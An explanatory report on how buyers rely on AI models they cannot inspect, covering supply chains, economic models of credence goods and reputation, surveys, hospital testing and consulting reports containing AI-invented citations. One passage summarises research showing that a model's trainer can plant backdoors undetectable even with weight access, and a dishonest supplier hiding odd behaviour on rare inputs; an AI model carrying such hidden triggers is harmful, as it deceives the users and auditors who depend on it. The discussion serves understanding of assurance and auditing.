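# Trust without verification: how users and businesses rely on AI models they cannot audit

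## Why buyers cannot inspect AI models and what they rely on instead

Most people and businesses that use an artificial intelligence (AI) model have no way of examining it. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the output is useful. The company that trains the model, the developer, often keeps this file on its own or a partner's machines and sells answers by the request, so customers see only the text they send and the text they get back. Buyers who cannot judge medicine, car repairs or company shares for themselves rely on the seller's name, a certificate, an auditor's report or a contract, and buyers of AI do much the same. How well this protects them depends on what they could have found out for themselves and on who else in the supply chain can examine the model.

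### From the developer to the patient

Suppose a clinic with five doctors buys a note-taking tool that records each consultation and drafts the medical note for the doctor to sign. The firm that sells the tool rents the model inside it from the developer that trained it, through a cloud company that runs the model in its data centres.

The developer sees more of the model than anyone else, including the weights, the training data and its own test results, both published and unpublished. But it has never seen the clinic, and it will probably not hear when a note is wrong. The cloud company knows which version of the model it loaded onto its machines and how long each request took, but it relies mostly on what the developer says about how that version was trained and on what data.

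The software vendor has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights or the machines that run it. The vendor knows some things the developer doesn't, such as the standing instructions it sends with every recording and perhaps how often doctors rewrite the drafts. But if the cloud company quietly served a cheaper model under the same name, the vendor would have only the outputs as evidence.

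The clinic is the deployer, the business that uses the model on its own cases. It sees a product, a price, a contract and perhaps a certificate, but not the vendor's instructions to the model or where the recordings go after the doctor signs the note. Unless the vendor tells it, the clinic may not know whose model it is paying for. The doctor was in the room and can tell whether a draft matches what the patient said, at least while the memory is fresh. The patient was also in the room but had no part in choosing the tool and may never read the note, yet is the one who gets hurt if it leaves out an allergy.

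Knowledge of the model decreases along the chain from developer to doctor, while knowledge of the case increases. The developer could examine the model but has no patients to try it on, and the doctor who treats the patients cannot examine the model. People further down the chain rely on the word or service of the cloud company and the vendor, but neither company has a full view of both the model and the case.

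### What stands in the way of inspection

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Outsiders who assess these companies rely mostly on what the companies choose to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these releases rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

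Letting an outside evaluator examine a developer's evidence helps buyers less than they might hope. The evaluator METR examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. The redactions may be justified, as Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential. Even so, readers of the assessment can't retrace how METR reached its conclusions.

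A clinic could do little with most of the secret material anyway, because clinics lack the skill to read it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues observe in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that seeing how a model reasons gives people grounds for trust only if they already have some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. When a task needs expert knowledge, even a simple and fully visible model gives a layperson no such grounds.

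Checking the output takes less expertise but more time. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare one draft with its recording, checking 200 drafts takes about 17 hours, which a clinic can manage. If around 5% of drafts contain an error, the clinic's estimate of that rate will probably be within three percentage points of the truth. But if one draft in 10,000 leaves out a drug allergy, the chance that *n* checks all miss the fault is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. To push that chance below 5%, the clinic must check about 30,000 drafts, which takes 2,500 hours of doctors' time. The monitoring cost, meaning the time, money and skill that go into one check, is the same in both cases, but the rare fault requires far more checks.

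It also takes longer than the product will stay the same. If each of the five doctors sees 20 patients a day, the clinic needs 300 working days to produce 30,000 drafts. In that time the developer may have replaced the model, and the vendor may have rewritten its instructions, perhaps more than once. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

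Some developers publish their models' weights, which removes some of the secrecy because anyone with suitable machines can download the model and run it privately. But even a buyer who has the weights may be unable to find a backdoor, a secret way of changing the model's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no feasible test will find, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof for that level of access covers only two simple kinds of model, both very different from a modern language model.

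### Search, experience and credence

These obstacles make some things harder for a buyer to learn than others. Economists sort product qualities by when, if ever, the buyer finds out about them.

Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated search qualities, which a shopper can judge before paying, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which a shopper can judge only through use, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot readily judge even afterwards. A car owner who drives away from the garage knows that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. With a credence good, the buyer cannot readily judge the quality that matters, or whether the good suited their need at all. The seller often knows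 the answer and profits from giving a particular one. Economists have since reproduced this temptation to mislead in laboratory markets.

An AI model has all three kinds of quality. Speed is roughly a search quality, because the clinic can time the tool in a free trial, though nothing guarantees the same speed later. Accuracy on the clinic's own cases is an experience quality, provided somebody compares drafts with recordings. Published figures don't make accuracy a search quality, because the clinic's patients, accents and specialties are not the ones in the test.

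Data handling is a credence quality. The tool works the same way whether the vendor deletes each recording or keeps it for ten years, and if the recordings leak, the clinic may never learn which company in the chain lost them.

Like data handling, rare failures are in practice hidden from buyers, even though each one could in principle be observed. The arithmetic above is one reason. Goldwasser and colleagues give another in their example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure accuracy fairly easily by testing the model on applications it has held back. But these random spot checks will miss odd behaviour on inputs that seldom occur, and a dishonest supplier could deliberately put the odd behaviour on exactly those inputs. A good score on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about unusual ones.

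The sorting depends on the use as well as the software. If the clinic asked the same model to suggest diagnoses, accuracy would become closer to a credence quality. A patient who gets better might have got better anyway, and a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion may never see the case again. With note-taking, someone who was present can check the notes against a recording. Buyers whose task leaves no such record have more trouble checking accuracy, however good the model is.

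### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Someone who cannot check everything has to decide how much to check. Reliance means acting on the output. A doctor who signs a draft relies on it, even after checking every line against the recording. Trust begins when the doctor checks less. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of users and developers, treats trust as reduced monitoring when monitoring takes resources. One merit of this definition is that an observer can measure trust by whether the doctor opens the recording.

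Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts a model when the person believes it will keep to some contract, stated or implied, and accepts being exposed to harm if it does not. They reserve the word "reliance" for machines to which the user attributes no human-like intent, which is narrower than its ordinary use. They also insist on spelling out the contract. This matters for the clinic, which might reasonably trust the tool to get drug names right but not trust the vendor to delete recordings.

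A doctor may think poorly of the tool but sign its drafts unread because the waiting room is full. That doctor trusts the tool a great deal if trust means reduced monitoring, but hardly at all under the other definition. Reduced monitoring seems the better guide to how exposed a buyer is, because an error that nobody looks for reaches the patient regardless of what the doctor believed.

Trust is warranted when it matches the trusted party's actual reliability. Checking only one draft in fifty is sensible if a tool almost never errs, but reckless if it errs often. Jacovi and colleagues also require that the reliability cause the trust. They use the example of a polished interface. A developer with a large budget tends to have both a good interface and a good model, so a user who judges the model by its interface will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same,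 that user's trust would not change. They suggest testing for this by measuring users' trust, handicapping the model, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

This standard is hard for a company's reputation to meet. If customers cannot tell when quality falls, the company may keep its reputation for years afterward, and any match between their trust and the product's quality during that time will be luck.

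### When outsiders guess

When developers don't publish information about a model, outsiders estimate it, and their estimates can be far off. One example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which lawmakers have used to decide which models a law applies to. The research group Epoch AI tries to find or estimate this figure for every notable model. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models on Epoch's list had no figure, many of them the newest leading models.

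On 4 December 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

In the thread that backslashN (2026) opened in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the outside commenter Vladimir Nesov publicly revised a guess about the Claude Opus 4 series within about a day. The earlier figure was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the work of 50,000 high-end Nvidia chips, and the new guess was about 25,000 chips. To make the new guess fit what Anthropic seemed to earn from running the models, Nesov had to change three assumptions together: the number format used in training, how fully the chips are kept busy when the model answers requests, and how much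 text the model was trained on per parameter. Outsiders can't observe any of these directly. Several quite different models fit the same visible facts, and Nesov had picked the wrong one. Nesov also noted that Anthropic's word "most" allows for its largest models having used more.

The correction came from Anthropic, which might like to look efficient, and outsiders have to take its word for it. However, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that disclosure would hurt the company competitively. McCandlish also defended lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a change McCandlish expected to bring more Claude models under regulation. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves somewhat more belief, but outsiders still cannot verify it.

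A clinic also holds beliefs it cannot check about its note-taking tool, such as where recordings go or how carefully someone tested the model on medical speech. These matter more to the clinic than the tool's training compute, but it has put much less work into them than Nesov put into counting chips.

### The substitutes

Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways in which people come to trust a model from its behaviour without understanding its workings: an expert vouches for it, it builds up a record in real use, or it does well on a test. Each of them moves the question along. A buyer who goes by a test score is trusting the test, and a buyer who goes by an expert has to decide which experts deserve it. The same is true of the things that buyers of AI lean on in practice:

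- the reputation of the developer or vendor, meaning what buyers believe about it from its past conduct, together with the future custom it would lose if they stopped believing it
- leaderboards, benchmark scores and download counts
- the word of a reseller or hosting service that it is serving the model it advertises
- security certificates and trust seals, in which a third party states that a company met a named standard at a given time or over a given period
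- audits that the examined company commissions and pays for
- reports by outside evaluators whom a developer has let in
- contracts, legal liability and insurance, which mostly settle who bears the loss after something has gone wrong

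## How much users and businesses check before relying on AI

A doctor can rely on a vendor's certificate and still compare a few drafts with their recordings. Surveys give some idea of how often people make checks like this, but the answers are self-reported.

### What people say about trust and checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, but KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells help with making AI trustworthy, paid for part of it.

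The survey asked all respondents how willing they were to trust AI, either in general or in a particular use. 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The survey defines trust as a willingness to rely on a system's output or to share information with it. Because this is an attitude, someone could score high on it and still check every output.

Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% of respondents with jobs had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Only these respondents, about two-thirds of the sample, were asked about checking at work. The 66% counts everyone who did not answer "never", including 24% who answered "rarely", so 42% did it sometimes or more often. The 56% who reported making mistakes at work because of AI also includes people who answered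 "rarely".

Employees were also asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, and 56% said most of the time or always, while only 4% said never. This is compatible with the 66%, because an employee who usually verifies but once pasted in a paragraph unread belongs in both groups. Overall, around two in five employees go without checking fairly often.

The true share may be higher. Gillespie and colleagues made the survey anonymous but still expect that some people were too embarrassed to admit careless use. People may also count a quick skim as verifying. AI models have improved a great deal in the nearly two years since people answered, which would justify somewhat less checking, but the survey doesn't show whether people have cut back more than they should.

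In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Some people presumably rely on tools they have doubts about.

In a narrower survey from 2026, compliance teams, whose job is to keep a company within the rules, were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine if they skipped checks on AI output (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). Skipping these checks may not have caused the fines, since a team that skips them may well be careless about other checks.

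### Whom people trust, and what they say would reassure them

Gillespie and colleagues also asked how much confidence people had in different institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Universities and health care institutions ranked highest, with 78% to 88% of people at least moderately confident in them. For big technology companies, the figure was 64% in advanced economies and 84% in emerging ones. For national governments, it was 58% and 65% respectively. This is awkward for buyers because the leading models come from companies rather than universities or hospitals.

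Confidence of this sort seems to matter more to trust than knowledge of AI does. In a statistical model of which beliefs best predict trust, the strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined confidence in these bodies with a belief that existing laws make AI safe. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11, and worry about risks −0.08. The weights don't establish causation, because people who already like AI may think better of everyone involved in it.

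Many of these beliefs also have little basis. Although 43% of respondents thought current laws adequate, 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them thought the laws adequate without knowing of any.

Most respondents said that each measure they were asked about would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their data out of the system ranked highest, at 86%, and 84% wanted someone to monitor its accuracy and reliability. Assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74%. But without outside confirmation, an ordinary user would usually have to take the company's word that anyone monitors accuracy, so independent assurance could give people a reason to believe that several of the other measures are in place.

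Agreeing with a survey item has no consequences for the respondent, and people may behave differently when they see a real seal on a real product. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same answers, attaching a well-known developer's name or a quality label for only one group, and recording who checks them. Some of the answers would have to be wrong, because if the label reduces checking of right and wrong answers equally, it has increased trust without helping people tell which answers to trust. The experimenter would also have to use different models, because a label could still help buyers if it appeared mostly on the more accurate ones.

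Data on hospitals' AI use are only a rough substitute for such an experiment. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals using electronic health record software from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than hospitals with other suppliers, after allowing for size, ownership and finances. Epic's name may have reassured these hospitals, but AI built into the records system is also easier to install, and Richwine and colleagues lean towards that explanation.

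### Hospitals that test models on their own patients

Hospitals are better able to check AI than most users. A hospital can compare a predictive model's estimates, such as a patient's risk of getting worse, with what later happened to its patients. As with the clinic's note-taking tool, the useful test is how well the model works at that hospital.

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, analyzed 2023 survey responses from more than 2,400 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

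These percentages cover all predictive models, including ones hospitals built themselves, so they probably overstate how much hospitals check the models they buy. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, and Nong's team attributes this to the similar skills that building and testing require. Richer hospitals and those in larger groups also tested more. Nearly four in five of the hospitals using models got some from the company that supplied their records system, and 24% got all of them from that company.

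Testing has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% also monitored models after putting them into use.

How reassuring these numbers are depends on what counts as a test. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the question as asking what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated on data "from their hospital or health system". A test at another hospital in the same system would count, and a very small test might too.

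Hospitals that don't test a model locally can end up relying on one that performs poorly. Epic sold a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

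Those figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model would flag about 22 of those cases, miss 44 and raise roughly 160 false alarms. A nurse sees these alerts one patient at a time and can't easily add them up. But a hospital that ran the model on 1,000 past stays would have had enough cases to place the detection rate between about 22% and 44%, which is poor even at the upper end. Staff would have had to establish which patients really had sepsis, but 1,000 stays is far fewer than the 30,000 checks the clinic would need to look for its rare allergy error.

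Since then hospitals have moved quickly into generative AI, the kind that writes text. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 had adopted it, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from recorded consultations, as the clinic's tool does. Among adopters of generative AI, 85% used tools from outside developers and only 29% had any of their own, compared with 55% for predictive AI. If hospitals gain the skill to test models by building them, local testing may well be rarer for generative tools, though doctors can check notes more easily than risk scores.

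### Errors that passed through several hands

The clinic's chain of suppliers is fairly short. When a government hires a consulting firm and the firm uses AI, readers of the final report may be relying on a model without knowing it.

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review whether the computer system behind its welfare penalties was working as intended. The department put Deloitte's 237-page report on its website in July 2025. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. The book did not exist, and neither did some of the other works the report cited. The report also attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge.

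The department does not seem to have found these errors itself. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (Australia's freedom of information law) include an urgent message to Deloitte on 22 August, sent after a journalist passed on an academic's concerns. The Finance Department also learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' press release about a Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

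A client that approves some uses of AI still has little protection against uses that a contractor doesn't declare. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had assessed a business case and agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Finance Department that staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes without telling it that AI was the cause.

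Deloitte repaid the last instalment of A$97,587, less than a quarter of its A$440,000 contract. It corrected the references and the legal summary, but it stood by its findings, which the department still accepted. In a letter of 14 October 2025, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Another case emerged the following month. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) says it involved work for a Canadian provincial government. Deloitte acknowledged errors there too and submitted a corrected version, according to Ghani in *AI content review is crucial*.

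In the best-documented case from 2026, no client had paid for the report. The Canadian arm of EY, another large accounting and consulting firm, published a 44-page study of fraud in customer loyalty schemes in late 2025 to advertise its cybersecurity business. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked the references and found that more than half of the titles did not match any real source and almost all of the web addresses were broken or fake. GPTZero sells a tool for finding invented citations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, but anyone can repeat the check by following the references. Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* reports that more than 70% of the study's 27 citations were invented or wrong.

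EY withdrew the study in May 2026 and said that it was not connected to work for any client, according to BIIA's *EY removes loyalty rewards study after AI hallucinations found*. GPTZero traced one of the study's imaginary sources, a supposed McKinsey report, to a post on an obscure financial technology site six months earlier. EY's study repeated the reference word for word. Before the withdrawal, an article in *The Canberra Times* cited the study, and more than 60 Australian newspapers carried the article. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity also gave answers based on the study when GPTZero asked them about loyalty fraud. EY's name may have helped the material spread, but nobody knows how far it would have spread without it.

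The other two "Big Four" accounting firms had similar trouble that summer. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). GPTZero counted only 5 accurate citations out of 45 in the report, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). The summaries in the OECD's database of AI incidents are themselves AI-generated. In July, The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) covered marketing reports by PwC in the Middle East. There were four, published between 2024 and 2026, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026).

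These cases show that a famous firm's name does not guarantee that anyone there checked the references. They cannot be used to estimate how often consultants' reports contain such errors, because GPTZero searches for bad reports and publicises the ones it finds, and nobody has published a count of the sound ones.

### Good and bad reasons for not checking

It is often sensible not to check. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches the error with probability *d*, and catching it prevents a loss *L*. A check that costs *c* is then worth making when

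*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the clinic example, suppose that comparing a draft with its recording takes $15 worth of a doctor's time. If 5% of drafts contain an error and the doctor catches 80% of them, checking every draft is worthwhile only if the average error would cost more than $375. Many errors are much less serious than that. A missing drug allergy is worse but rarer, say one draft in 10,000. If the doctor spends $1 worth of time checking only the allergy line, and again catches 80% of omissions, the check is worthwhile if a missed allergy would cost more than $12,500, which it easily could. So the doctor might reasonably skim most of the note but read the allergy line every time.

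This calculation can give different results for the doctor and the patient. A doctor who counts only the harm to themselves will use a smaller *L* and check less than the patient would want. An employee who pastes AI text into a report may save an hour and leave the employer to deal with any mistake. Not checking is then rational for the person who decides, but it may leave everyone else worse off. People may also skip a check because they assume that someone else has already made it.

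Complacent users, by contrast, would gain from checking, even counting only the effects on themselves, but do not do it, perhaps from habit or because the output looks polished. Gillespie and colleagues use "complacent" for relying on AI output without evaluating it, but their question could not distinguish these users from people for whom checking is not worthwhile. It did not cover what the output was for, how long a check would have taken or how reliable the tool had been, so somebody who uses an unchecked suggestion for a lunch menu gives the same answer as somebody who sends off an unchecked safety report.

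They found that employees under more strain reported more complacent use, with a moderate correlation of 0.31. This fits both explanations equally well. Strain might make people less vigilant, but it also leaves them less time to check, which makes skipping a check more reasonable.

The hospital figures look more like a response to how hard testing is and how much is at stake. Hospitals with the skills to build models can test more easily, and they do more of it. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals were also more likely to test locally if they used models to predict inpatients' risks than if they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up, as one would expect if they saved their effort for the most important decisions. Nong's team suspects that some hospitals wrongly think of administrative models as low-risk. If so, those hospitals were considering the stakes but misjudging them.

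Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the consulting firms. At two minutes each, looking up all 27 references in EY's study would have taken less than an hour, and any of the three employees named as its authors could have done it. Ghani thinks it almost impossible that nobody reviewed reports like these, and suggests that reviewers were looking for the mistakes people make, such as a wrong calculation, and did not expect a source that did not exist. If so, the reviewers did check, but with a low *d*. Deloitte, however, admitted that its staff had not followed its review process, which suggests that some checks were skipped.

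Senator Barbara Pocock, a critic of the contract, argued that governments hire consultants for expertise they lack. A client in that position, unlike Deloitte, cannot easily judge the analysis, but the department could have looked up a book title. Rudge was immediately suspicious of the book, while an official with no background in welfare law would have had to pick references and search for each one. Checking ten might have been enough to find a false one, depending on how many were false, which the department could not have known beforehand.

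To tell whether people skip checks sensibly or out of complacency, a researcher would have to record how much each task mattered, how long a check took and how often the output was wrong, and then see whether people checked more when it was worth the time. In the clinic, this would mean finding out whether doctors open the recording more often when the patient takes several drugs than when the patient has a cold.

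## How reputation can keep a seller honest, and when it cannot

A clinic that rarely checks its note-taking tool may still get honest service, because the vendor wants to keep the clinic's business. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when this motive is strong enough to keep a seller honest, and researchers have since tested it in laboratory markets, with students and more recently with AI agents. Whether it works depends heavily on how likely someone is to notice the cheating.

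### When honesty pays

Suppose the vendor charges the clinic a price *p* of $10,000 a year. Honest service, which means running the advertised model, costs the vendor *H* = $6,000 a year. Cheating by secretly running a cheaper, worse model would cost *L* = $4,000. A dollar received next year is worth less than a dollar to the vendor today, partly because of interest and partly because the vendor may not survive the year. Call its value today *d*, say $0.90.

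An honest vendor earns *p* − *H*, or $4,000, this year and every year after. The whole stream is worth

(*p* − *H*)/(1 − *d*) = $4,000/0.1 = $40,000.

A cheating vendor earns *p* − *L*, or $6,000, but only until someone finds out. Let *q* be the chance, each year, that this happens and the vendor loses all its custom. Each further year's income then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *q* as well as *d*, and honesty pays if

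(*p* − *H*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*p* − *L*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

If the chance of exposure is 20% a year, cheating is worth about $21,400, so honesty is more profitable. If the chance is 1%, cheating is worth about $55,000. At the break-even chance of about 5.6%, the vendor could expect to cheat for about 18 years before anyone noticed.

A little algebra turns the condition into

*q* ≥ ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*H* − *L*)/(*p* − *H*).

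The right-hand side is the lowest chance of detection that keeps the vendor honest. It rises with the saving from cheating and falls with the profit on honest service. If competition forced the price down to $7,000, the vendor would lose less by being caught, and *q* would have to be at least 22%. A struggling start-up that valued a dollar next year at only $0.50 today would stay honest only if *q* were at least 50%, even at the original price.

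This simplifies a condition that Klein and Leffler (1981) derived in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* for sellers whose promises no court could enforce. In their basic model, every buyer hears about cheating before the next purchase, so *q* is 1. Even then, honesty fails if competition pushes the price down to the honest cost, because a seller who makes no profit on future sales loses nothing by giving them up. Buyers who understand this won't pay extra for quality they can't see, and sellers end up offering only the minimum. The price therefore has to include a premium. Klein and Leffler quote an earlier version of this idea from Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

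Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out that once prices settle in such a market, a good product must sell for at least its honest cost plus the interest rate times the saving from cheating. An earlier version of the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), also treated qualities that buyers sometimes fail to observe, which in effect divides the interest rate by the chance of detection, *q*. At the example's interest rate of about 11%, the vendor would have to charge at least $6,222 if the clinic always noticed cheating within the year, $10,000 if *q* were 5.6%, and more than $28,000 if *q* were 1%. The clinic would be better off typing its own notes at a price well below $28,000.

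The premium repays the losses a vendor takes while building its reputation. A new vendor can charge only what the worst product is worth, so it has to provide honest service at a loss until buyers learn how good it is. A minimum quality standard can reduce the premium. If a rule stopped the vendor from spending less than $5,000 on the service, cheating would save only half as much, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 5.6% to 2.8%.

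By the same reasoning, an expensive brand is some evidence of honesty, because an owner caught cheating would lose the money spent on building it. But that holds only if cheating would be discovered. If *q* is nearly zero, a vendor can save money by cheating and still keep its brand.

### What the condition assumes

The formula is simple because it leaves a lot out. Klein and Leffler state several of these assumptions openly:

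- **Buyers know who the seller is.** The clinic may not know which developer's model is inside its tool, so a developer that let quality slip might lose little custom over it. If buyers can't tell sellers apart, one seller's cheating damages them all, and each has less reason to hold back.
- **Buyers talk to each other and remember.** Forgetful buyers, or a steady supply of new and uninformed ones, make cheating more profitable and raise the premium needed to prevent it.
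- **Exposure costs the seller everything.** If the vendor would lose only half its customers, the required *q* doubles to about 11%. Whether AI companies lose even that many is a question for evidence.
- **The seller can't come back under a new name.**
- **Honest sellers never get the blame.** Suppose an honest vendor has a 5% chance each year of losing all its custom over something it did not do. Honesty is then worth only about $27,600, and *q* has to reach about 13%.
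- **Whoever decides to cheat cares about the company's future.** A manager who plans to leave next year may not.
- **Sellers care only about money.** This assumption makes sellers look worse than many of them are.

Even where buyers could observe a fault, the chance *q* that they do may be too low to keep the vendor honest. Suppose the vendor saves money by skipping tests, and one draft in 10,000 leaves out a drug allergy as a result. The clinic produces about 25,000 drafts a year. If the doctors compare one draft in fifty with its recording, they check 500 and have a 4.9% chance of catching at least one omission, just short of the 5.6% needed. If twenty such clinics shared their findings, the chance that at least one would catch an omission would be 63%. However, a single omission wouldn't prove that the vendor had skipped tests, since a careful vendor's tool makes mistakes too.

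Comparing notes tells the clinics little about data handling, because none of them can observe it. Reputation may therefore give the same vendor a strong reason to get drug names right but almost no reason to keep a promise to delete recordings. Accurate drug names may also be weak evidence that the vendor handles data carefully, since a vendor that knew buyers made this inference could put its effort into whatever they were able to see.

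Delay also weakens reputation. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation can work only imperfectly, even when buyers eventually learn a product's quality, because it rewards good quality only after a lag.

### A laboratory market for credence goods

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested reputation against other remedies by having 936 students trade an imaginary expert service for real money. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played 16 rounds. In each round, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious. Only the seller learned which, after the buyer agreed to trade. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, who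 had to pay the seller whether or not the treatment worked. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

Sellers set a price for each treatment before trading and could then cheat. They could undertreat, by giving the cheap treatment for a serious problem, or overcharge, by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. They could also overtreat, by giving the expensive treatment for a minor problem, but they rarely did.

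The experiment had 16 versions, one for each combination of four rules switched on or off. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition let them choose among all four sellers instead of accepting the one the computer assigned. Verifiability forced sellers to charge for the treatment they had actually given. Liability forced them to solve the problem.

Dulleck and colleagues summarised each market by its efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved. A score of 0 means that people did no better than if nobody had traded, and a score of 1 means that everyone traded and every buyer received the right treatment. The right treatment costs 4 points on average, so each trade can create 6 points of value, or 3 per person, which is 1.4 more than the 1.6 each would get without trading. With none of the four rules in force, sellers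 averaged 2.69 points a round and buyers 1.00, so the average person earned about 0.245 points more than without trading. Dividing 0.245 by 1.4 gives an efficiency of 0.18.

The table gives results for seven of the versions Dulleck and colleagues ran. It shows undertreatment as a share of the serious problems that sellers treated.

| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
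|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 0.18 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 0.27 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 0.13 |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 0.14 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 0.16 |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | impossible | 0.30 |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 0.84 |

The rise in efficiency from 0.18 to 0.27 in the second row was not statistically significant. More buyers traded when they could recognise the sellers, but sellers undertreated them about as often as before. Buyers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, compared with 1.00 in the anonymous market, while sellers earned more. Buyers would have earned 1.6 by not trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even have harmed buyers by making them too trusting.

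Reputation reduced overcharging but not undertreatment. This is odd because a buyer whose problem remained unsolved knew that the seller had undertreated them, whereas a buyer who paid the higher price couldn't be sure what they had received. One possible explanation is that overcharging was less profitable. It brought in only the gap between the two posted prices, typically about 2.5 points, while undertreating saved the seller 4 points. Sellers who wanted to look honest may have given up the smaller gain.

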